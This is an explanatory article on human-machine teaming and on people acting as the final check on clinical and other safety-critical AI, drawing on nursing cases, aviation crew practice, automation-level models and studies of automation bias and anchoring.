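# Human-machine teaming in safety-critical work: AI support with a person as the final check

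## What is human-machine teaming, and what does a final check involve?

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and a machine depend on each other's contributions and can adjust to each other. It grew out of human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of what researchers know about it comes from aviation, medicine and robotics. It matters most in safety-critical work, where an error can kill, injure or cause major damage. Organisations that use AI in such work usually keep a person as the final check, the last point at which someone can stop or change a result before it takes effect.

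### Four jobs in one case

A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Euronews (2025) adds that the protocol called for a large dose immediately. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument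 ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The story is still useful because it shows four jobs that most discussions of "human oversight" treat as one. Proposing means producing a candidate answer; here the software proposed sepsis and the protocol proposed fluids. Checking means comparing the candidate with other evidence, which Hart did at the bedside. Deciding means settling what will happen. The charge nurse decided first, by treating the flag as enough, and the physician then decided again. Acting means carrying out the decision, which would also have been Hart's job.

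The software only flagged the patient as likely to have sepsis. A protocol called for fluids in flagged patients, and a colleague gave the instruction to start them, all before anyone had checked whether the treatment suited this patient.

### Who does which job

Much clinical AI follows the Henderson pattern, in which the machine proposes and a person approves. This design is AI-first, meaning that the person sees the machine's answer before forming their own. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report for the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real ones. On a night shift, she reads AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders, looks for errors and suggests corrections. This composite example can't show how common such shifts are, but it shows that the pattern can extend beyond a single flag to whole documents that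 a nurse has to check against the chart.

In a role reversal, the person does the work and the machine checks it. Hart would enter a treatment himself, and a critiquing system would then flag the kidney failure listed in the record. A critiquing system is software that comments on a person's proposed answer without first giving its own. Role reversal is a person-first design because the person commits to an answer before the machine contributes anything.

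The person and the machine can also each reach an answer without seeing the other's, and someone then resolves any differences. UC Davis Health came fairly close to this when it piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, alongside its existing monitors. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that nurses caught the really sick patients much faster than the device did. The hospital put it more mildly, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over current monitoring, and it chose not to adopt them. Running both in parallel doubles the work, but it let the hospital compare the two systems.

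In the remaining arrangement, the machine acts and a person audits by reviewing a sample of finished work to judge the system as well as individual cases. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically summoned a hospital's rapid response team. The hospital saw more activations and fewer inpatient deaths, but this is an association, so other changes could explain some of the drop in deaths. The alert also only sent people to a bedside, where they could still judge for themselves, so a false alarm led to no more than an unnecessary visit.

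Real systems often mix these patterns. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes an example at Duke University Hospital. The developers had learned from earlier software that frontline staff, tired of alerts, might be the wrong people to receive more of them, so they sent the output of their model, Sepsis Watch, to the rapid response team's nurses instead. The model proposes by giving a risk score, a nurse checks it against the patient's chart and contacts the emergency physician, and the physician decides. In a qualitative study of the same programme, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, physicians said they were more likely to ignore ordinary alerts in the record, whereas an interruption by a person got their attention immediately. Their accounts don't show whether the nurses passed on the right patients.

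### The airline precedent

Airlines had to split acting and checking between two people well before hospitals had to split them between a person and a machine. On a modern flight deck, one pilot flies and the other monitors. In the NASA paper *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace the training behind this to the late 1960s and 1970s, when mechanical failures had become rare enough that most new accidents involved the crew. United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel, and Eastern Air Lines flight 401 crashed after a faulty landing gear indicator distracted its crew. Airlines and government responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the people, equipment and information available to them.

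One of its tools is the routine "verbalize, verify, monitor". The pilot flying says what they are about to do, such as change the autopilot's mode. The monitoring pilot confirms that the change fits the crew's plan. The pilot flying then makes the change, and both watch whether the aircraft does what they expected. The crew therefore checks both the intention and the result, and the first check comes when they can still drop the change without consequences.

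Crews also learn in training to expect errors and to call out their own and each other's. Earlier generations of pilots had a reason to play errors down, because admitting one hurt them professionally and socially. Hart had no convention of calling out errors to rely on, and his objection came across as defiance. Roles also stay flexible. When something goes wrong, a captain may hand the first officer both the flying and the radio so that the captain can work on the problem.

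The analogy with AI is imperfect. Two pilots share training and standard procedures, and they can ask each other to explain a decision. A nurse who sees a sepsis flag with only a score has no one to ask why the system flagged the patient.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels to describe how much a machine does. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it "decides to". At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

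The final check disappears between levels 6 and 7. Up to level 6, a person can stop the result before it takes effect, but from level 7 on, they can only audit it afterward. From level 8 on, the audit also depends on someone asking for the records or the machine providing them unprompted.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the Henderson case, the software gathered and analysed data with little human help, the protocol supplied the decision, and a nurse had to carry it out by hand, so no single number describes the system's automation. The system was nominally at about level 4, offering one suggestion for staff to consider, but the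 charge nurse treated the suggestion as settled, which left Hart with only something like the veto of level 6.

Critics say that a one-dimensional scale misleads designers even when they apply it with care. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "mind-limiting" because it implies that every gain in automation must reduce human control. He also cites a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board, which found the levels unproductive as a basis for planning. He adds that Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In an exchange with the human factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that the predictions differ from the observations.

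Some of this criticism is unfair to the 2000 paper, which starts from the idea that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Its criteria for a good design begin with effects on people, such as workload and loss of skill. But the scale leaves out most of what Hart needed. Two systems can both be at level 5 even if one shows the nurse which measurements raised the score and gives her ten minutes, while the other shows a red box and an "approve" button.

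### What joint work requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people coordinate with one another and names four requirements for joint activity.

- The parties enter a "Basic Compact", an agreement, often unspoken, to work toward shared goals, to repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and to signal before dropping out.
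- Each party can predict reasonably well what the others will do.
- Each party can redirect the others as conditions and priorities change.
- The parties maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share, and watch for signs that it is eroding.

Common ground takes work even among people. The paper describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned to make sure.

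The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. A machine would have to take part in the compact, which includes signalling when it can no longer do its job. It would have to model what the people are doing and whether they are in trouble, behave predictably, accept direction, make its own status and intentions obvious, and interpret people's signals. It would also have to negotiate goals when the situation changes, plan in a way that lets it and the people adjust to each other, direct people's attention sensibly, and limit the effort that coordination takes.

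In aviation, this signalling can fail when an autopilot compensates for ice on a wing without any outward sign until it nears the limit of its authority. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that an alarm whose threshold ignores context tends to go off too early or too late. Alarms that go off too early are a problem in hospitals. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, gave Scientific American an estimate that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk.

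Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compact. A future system, they added, might be a team member in the way that a young child or a novice is, literal-minded and insensitive to nuance. Language models have since made the point about literal-mindedness out of date. The doubts about whether machines could reveal their status and intentions have held up better. A model can now explain itself fluently, but the explanation may not reflect the process that led to the answer, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni warns in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*

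### Coactive design, and a table for the nurse

The ten challenges describe what a machine should be like, but don't specify what to build. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tried to provide that guidance for robots. Their central idea is interdependence, the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. A dependency is "hard" when one party lacks something the task requires, and "soft" when it offers a chance to do the job better, such as through a warning or a progress report. Solving one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way then needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

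Three properties make such relationships workable. *Observability* means that each party lets the others see the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings. *Predictability* means that each party acts regularly enough for others to rely on its actions when they plan their own. *Directability* means that each party can influence the others' behaviour and accept influence in return, whether through commands, advice or a well-timed fact. The designer aims for enough of each to support the intended relationships. More is not always better, since too much information can get in the way.

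To find out how much is enough, the designer draws up an interdependence table. It lists the steps of the task and what each requires, then rates each possible performer alongside whoever might help. In the performer's column, green means able to do the step, yellow means less than fully reliable, orange means some capacity but not enough, and red means no capacity. In the supporter's column, green means that help improves efficiency, yellow means that it improves reliability, orange means that the performer cannot manage without it, and red means that no help is possible. A short version for the Henderson case might look like this.

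| Step | Performer | Supporter | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan all records for signs of sepsis | Software: yellow | Nurse: yellow | Observability: the flag shows which measurements set it off |
| Judge whether the flag fits this patient | Software: orange | Nurse: orange | Directability: the nurse can enter "dialysis catheter" and the recommendation changes |
| The same step, with roles exchanged | Nurse: yellow | Software: yellow | Observability: any recorded kidney failure appears beside the flag |
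| Choose the treatment | Physician: yellow | Nurse: yellow | Predictability: everyone knows that an objection from the bedside pauses the protocol and goes to the physician |
| Give the treatment | Nurse: green | Software: red | Nothing from the software |

The ratings are debatable, and arguing about them is a good part of the exercise. Software that reads only the record cannot do the step in the second row without a nurse, yet the protocol in Henderson went straight from the first row to the last.

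Johnson and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when a designer skips a row. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, their team had to make a simulated humanoid robot pick up a hose. They recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back. The robot could not verify its grasp, and automatic playback gave the operator no chance to check it. After many failures, they let the script run step by step, with the next action on display. The operator could then see an error coming but could only abort and start over. The design worked once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the hose task, the team used about 50 scripts. Only half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight. It won the contest with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The contest result cannot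 separate the method from the skill of the people using it, but the hose task does show that the operator needed to be able to redirect the robot as well as watch it.

### High automation with high control, and the word "teammate"

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, reaches similar design advice from a different starting point. He replaces the single scale with separate axes for automation and human control, and argues that designers should often aim high on both. For example, a surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision than a bare hand would.

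Shneiderman accepts low human control for some tasks. Airbags and pacemakers should be highly automated because nobody has time to intervene, so they need extremely careful design and testing. Piano playing and cycling call for high human control and little automation because people want the mastery for its own sake. Danger lies at both extremes, which a recent restatement, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), calls over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single sensor, the manual did not mention it, and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch it off. His example of a remedy for excessive human control is train systems that keep engineers from speeding through curves.

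The framework shows that the trade-off is not inevitable, but it is less useful for telling whether a given system avoids it. St. Rose Dominican's spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. That description would place the sepsis software high on both axes, but Hart's experience places it elsewhere.

Shneiderman disagrees with the teaming researchers Johnson and colleagues on one point: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." He argues that computers should support human activities, and that designers who stop thinking of them as partners will keep human responsibility clear and make better use of what computers have and people lack, such as advanced sensors and powerful algorithms. Etzioni similarly objects in Communications of the ACM that "partner" anthropomorphises the machine, when only its answers matter. He adds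 that people can trust AI too much or too little, and that he has seen doctors discount its output too much.

The teaming researchers had mostly made their case before Shneiderman wrote, so it answers him only indirectly. Shively and colleagues argue that automation can now suggest courses of action and monitor the operator as well as the environment, and that people will get the most from it if the two sides back each other up and keep each other informed, as good crews do. Klein and colleagues add that people need a model of the machine as an agent in the activity, so a system its users barely notice is a bad one. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare lab at Johns Hopkins, treats teaming as a demand on the machine. She told Scientific American that people will not use a new team member that is disruptive or unintelligible.

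The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shneiderman also wants people to know what the automation is doing and to be able to steer it, and neither Klein nor Johnson claims that a robot can bear responsibility. But Johnson and colleagues want influence to run both ways, so that the machine may correct the person, while Shneiderman wants the person to operate the machine. For a final check, Shneiderman's caution seems right about authority, and the approach of Johnson and colleagues seems right about design. A nurse should be able to question a flag as freely as she would question a colleague, without owing it the deference she might owe a senior one.

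### Counting what a check catches

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a system's flags separate patients with a condition from those without it. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the system leaves unflagged. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 40 of them have sepsis, and the system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 percent each. It flags 32 of the 40 patients with sepsis and misses 8. Of the 960 patients without sepsis, it correctly leaves 768 unflagged and wrongly flags 192.

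People who rely on such a system can make two typical kinds of error. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as Hart would have done if he had treated the patient for sepsis she did not have. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Automation bias, the tendency to favor automated advice or the absence of an alert over other evidence, contributes to both. The *residual error* is the share of results that are still wrong after the check.

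In this invented example, a nurse who follows the software every time makes 192 errors of commission and 8 of omission. In a second case, she examines each flagged patient and judges seven out of eight correctly, for true and false flags alike.

| Group | Patients | Wrong if she always follows the software | Wrong if she examines flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has sepsis | 32 | 0 | 4 |
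| Flagged, no sepsis | 192 | 192 | 24 |
| Not flagged, has sepsis | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Not flagged, no sepsis | 768 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 36 |

Her check cuts the residual error from 20 percent to 3.6 percent. She also adds 4 errors by dismissing true flags. Her check doesn't catch the 8 patients the software missed, because nobody looked at them. To find them, she would have to examine all 776 unflagged patients, of whom about one in 97 has sepsis.

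Because sepsis is rare, only 32 of the 224 flags in the example, or 14 percent, are true, even though the software is right about four patients in five. Real systems show the same pattern. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version of a model that the records company Epic supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. Across 227,091 inpatient encounters in four health systems, the area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 would be guessing. The model ranked patients well, but a low share of its alerts were true and the alert burden was high. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5 percent of the patients flagged by the same model had sepsis when the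 results were counted by hospital stay, a common method. But the software recalculates its score repeatedly during a stay, and when each prediction was counted separately, the share fell to about 4 percent, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

### What a real check needs

The nurse in the example could judge seven out of eight flags correctly only because she examined the patients, which takes time. At five minutes each, examining the 224 flagged patients takes almost 19 hours. Examining the other 776 would take about 65 more. A hospital that gives her less time than she needs lowers her accuracy, even if she officially makes the final decision.

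The checker also needs *independent information*, meaning evidence that did not pass through the machine. Hart had this because he could see the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse the electronic record, which leaves out details such as how patients walk and how they answer questions. A checker who reviews only the data the software used can catch an error in its reasoning but not a gap in the data. The robot operators in the DARPA contest had a similar problem because the robot's hand blocked its view of the hose. The team had to build a second, movable view of the scene before anyone could tell whether the hand had gripped anything.

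Evidence is of little use without the *competence* to interpret it. Hart had to know what a large amount of fluid does to a patient whose kidneys are failing. When managers at UC Davis told nurses that BioButton could help detect hemorrhagic strokes early, Beebe could object because she knew which signs appear first. Trouble rousing the patient, slurred speech and loss of balance come early, while changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing, which the sensor measured, come late.

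Finally, the checker needs the *power to stop the result*. Legal duties of oversight and hospital policies can make a person responsible without giving them this power. The 737 MAX pilots formally commanded their aircraft but had not been trained to override software they did not know was there. Hart could refuse to start the fluids himself, but changing the order took a physician, who happened to be within earshot.

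## Why do people miss errors when they check a machine's work?

A checker can have enough time, independent information, competence and the power to stop the result, and still let an error through. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial process plants and flight decks, explains much of the reason. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate and the new task of watching the automation. A plant installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer may weigh more variables, faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant chose a computer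 because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement of those decisions can be trusted.

A checker can catch a machine's error when they have evidence that the machine did not use, as Adam Hart did in Henderson. Even then, people miss errors for several reasons.

### The arithmetic of a check

How much a check is worth depends on two numbers:

residual error = the machine's error rate × the chance that the person misses an error

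Here is an illustrative example. A machine gets 2 percent of its results wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of those errors. She misses 20 percent of 2 percent, so 0.4 percent of the results are still wrong after her check, or 4 in 1,000. Now suppose that her catch rate falls to 40 percent once she sees the machine's advice before looking at the case. The residual error rises to 1.2 percent, three times as much, with the same machine and the same reviewer. (The formula ignores errors she adds by overruling correct results.)

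The catch rate has to be measured on cases in which the machine was wrong and the reviewer had seen its answer. Organisations rarely have that number. They can't replace it by multiplying the machine's error rate by the reviewer's error rate when she works alone, because the two aren't independent. The machine's advice affects her judgement, and both tend to get the same cases wrong, especially when they read the same information.

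As another illustration, suppose 10,000 results contain 200 machine errors. The reviewer misses 20 percent of problems when she works alone, so the hospital expects her to miss 40 errors. But 50 of the 200 come from a fact that nobody entered in the record, and she reads only the record. She misses all 50, plus 20 percent of the other 150, for a total of 80. That is twice as many as the hospital expected, even though she was not careless.

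Published error rates also need care, because they depend on how often the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 percent of 5,264 observations, and in 12 observations (0.2 percent) the loss met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. This is good evidence that assistance need not do much damage. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so this harm occurred in one in ten of the observations where a pathologist could have adopted an error. A hospital planning to use a less accurate model would need to know the one-in-ten figure as well as the 0.2 percent.

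### Too little happening, or too much

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, published by Mackworth in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Detecting rare faults therefore requires an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box marked "reviewed" in a medical record probably has the same weakness.

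The reason attention fades is less settled. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that attentional capacity shrinks to fit a low workload. If so, a person with an easy monitoring job has less attention available when a fault appears, and making the job even easier could make the check less reliable. The theory is built from earlier research on workload and automation, so it does not establish how quiet a hospital shift has to be before reviewers start missing errors.

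When errors are rare, people also come to expect fewer of them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Paying more for a tool that fails less is reasonable, and the experiment did not measure checking. But a reviewer who expects few errors can also check less carefully. Suppose a better model halves the machine's errors from 2 to 1 percent, but the reviewer, who now sees fewer of them, misses 40 percent instead of 20. The share of outputs with an undetected error would stay at 0.4 percent.

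Complacency has nearly the opposite cause. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a nurse with six patients might stop opening the chart behind a risk score because the patient in the next bed needs her. Experts become complacent as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Paying less attention to a system that is usually right is a sensible way to manage several tasks, but it means people can miss the system's errors.

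People who try to attend to everything can also perform worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with a computer aid than without one. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

### Looking at the evidence and still following the advice

Automation bias differs from complacency because the person may look at the contrary evidence and still follow the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both, so they treat automation bias as more than an ordinary reasoning error. They found that it causes errors of omission and commission in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Adding a second signature may therefore not fix a weak check in a hospital, since both signatories will usually have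 seen the same flag.

An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. These figures don't indicate how often patients come to harm, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a product that was wrong on 30 percent of mammograms would not stay in clinical use for long. But they do show that experts can lose close to half of their accuracy when the machine is wrong, which is when their check matters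 most.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* qualifies the claim about instructions. In the study, 175 students classified samples of two-coloured "tissue" for an invented disease, and a warning about AI errors reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. This falls short of showing that a warning can prevent the bias, and because the disease was imaginary, the students had no medical knowledge to defend or abandon. Even so, the 2010 review should not be read as showing that what an organisation tells its staff makes no difference.

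### Anchoring on a draft

People who start from a number or a text tend to stay too close to it. This is anchoring, and researchers can measure it with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. If a pathologist estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30, she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Averaging the two estimates is often sensible, but direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so if her first estimate was right, she has approved a sample that could give a false negative.

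Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this task with 28 pathology experts. Each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with the output of a working AI system. In each round, half the images had a time limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its advice improved performance overall and influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. In about 7 percent of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been on the right side of the 25 percent threshold switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made them larger and increased the influence of the advice.

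Some of the 7 percent may have nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists vary a good deal on this task, and no group repeated it without advice, so an unknown number of experts would have crossed the threshold on a second look without the AI. This variation is a less likely explanation for the shift toward the AI's estimate.

A written draft anchors the reviewer to a whole answer, including its choice of what to mention. In a simulation summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each one, so only 25 to 35 percent caught it. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts were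 sent with no edits, and that 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Some of the errors were potentially harmful omissions, which are especially hard to catch because the draft contains no wrong sentence to correct. However, four drafts are a small sample, and without a group who wrote their own replies, the study can't show how many of the same omissions the physicians would have made unaided.

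### Losing the thread of the situation

Bainbridge described another problem: someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no mental picture of the process and must make decisions with minimal information. This has little to do with trust. People who control a process by hand do have such a picture, which consists less of raw readings than of the predictions and decisions they have already made and expect to need again. Bainbridge called it "working storage". It takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room fifteen minutes to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

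Automation can also hide warning signs from the people checking it. For example, an autopilot can mask the effect of ice on a wing by compensating for it. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of China Airlines flight 006 in 1985. The crew of the Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, the pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet out of control.

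A physician who opens an AI-written discharge summary only to sign it faces the same problem at a slower pace. She can compare each sentence with the chart, but because she did not assemble the history herself, she may not notice that Tuesday's blood test makes Monday's plan a bad one. Unlike the loss of skill over months and years, this can happen to a fully skilled person in a single afternoon.

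### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give fluent reasons for their advice. The most direct test of their effect on physicians is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the participants consulted the recommendations.

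Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the three altered cases accounted for the whole 14-point difference, the loss on those cases averaged roughly 28 points.

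The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, which limits what it can show about bias. Physicians given a corrupted recommendation received bad advice and also lacked the good advice that the other group had, so some of the 14 points must come from that lack. Still, the training did not keep the errors out of these physicians' answers.

The same pattern appears with a diagnostic aid for autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent of the time when it suggested a wrong one. They felt slightly more confident with the aid than without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not depend on whether the aid was right, so a supervisor can't rely on reviewers to report which of their approvals are likely to be wrong.

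People can still be misled by a machine's answer when they have its sources to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. The researchers did not plant the model's errors. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

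In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the citations supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23, even though they had committed to it first. These numbers are small, and perceived support was not randomly assigned, so a physician who was already half persuaded may have judged the source more favorably. The result is still plausible, because a citation looks like independent information, although here the system that produced the wrong answer had also selected the source.

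### The competence shadow

In safety engineering, the person may be checking a list of everything that could go wrong rather than a single answer. A hazard analysis sets out how a system could hurt someone and what would prevent it, and engineers increasingly have a language model write the first draft. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that the main danger is the hazards nobody considers once they have a plausible list. For a robot that looks after elderly people at home, a draft might cover mechanical failures and collisions quite well. The engineers might then check those entries without thinking about a resident with dementia who does not understand the robot's warning signal.

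Siddique describes four ways in which the AI's draft casts this "shadow". Its categories shape what engineers count as a hazard. Checking its entries takes effort that they could spend looking for other hazards. Engineers who find a hazard that isn't in the draft doubt themselves and may drop it. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule. In the model, each effect multiplies the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed by a factor below 1. Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of all hazards and the AI finds 65 percent, and that the engineer keeps everything the AI found.

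| Effect on the engineer, added one at a time | Assumed factor | Hazards found by engineer and AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94.8% |
| The draft's categories narrow the search | 0.8 | 88.8% |
| Most effort goes into verifying the draft | 0.3 | 72.1% |
| Engineers drop some findings that the draft lacks | 0.7 | 70.0% |
| Managers cut the time by 40 percent | 0.6 | 68.0% |

With these numbers, the engineer with the AI finds 68 percent of the hazards, while the engineer alone would have found 85 percent. Siddique's algebra shows that if the factors multiply and are this small, the pair does worse than the engineer alone. The factors are illustrative, and Siddique says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. By far the largest drop comes from the guess that an engineer who spends 30 percent of the effort on independent search keeps 30 percent of the ability to find new hazards. An engineer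 who spots the obvious hazards in the first hour would keep more than 30 percent.

Some of the paper's other numbers are unreliable. Siddique says the AI would need to be 74 percent accurate for the pair to match the engineer alone, but the paper's own formula gives about 84 percent. In the model, a person-first arrangement, in which the engineer writes the analysis and the AI then looks for gaps, finds 90 percent of hazards, but only if the engineer has the full time. With the same 40 percent cut in time, the formula gives about 67 percent, no better than the AI-first arrangement. With full time for both, the person-first arrangement finds 90 percent and the AI-first arrangement 70 percent. If the model is even roughly right, changing the order achieves very little unless the engineer also keeps the full time.

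The paper is more persuasive on shared blind spots. Suppose three engineers and an AI look for hazards separately, and each engineer misses 15 percent while the AI misses 35 percent. If their misses were independent, about one hazard in 850 would escape all four. Siddique instead assumes that 12 percent of hazards fall in a blind spot shared by all four, so the team finds 88 percent. Adding more engineers with the same blind spot would not raise that figure.

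The measured evidence comes from related work. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. This supports the general worry, but the consultants were not listing hazards. A direct test would give some engineers an AI draft and others a blank page for the same system, then count the hazards each group found that were not in the draft.

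### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The size of the effect varies between experiments, and some of that variation is probably real. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

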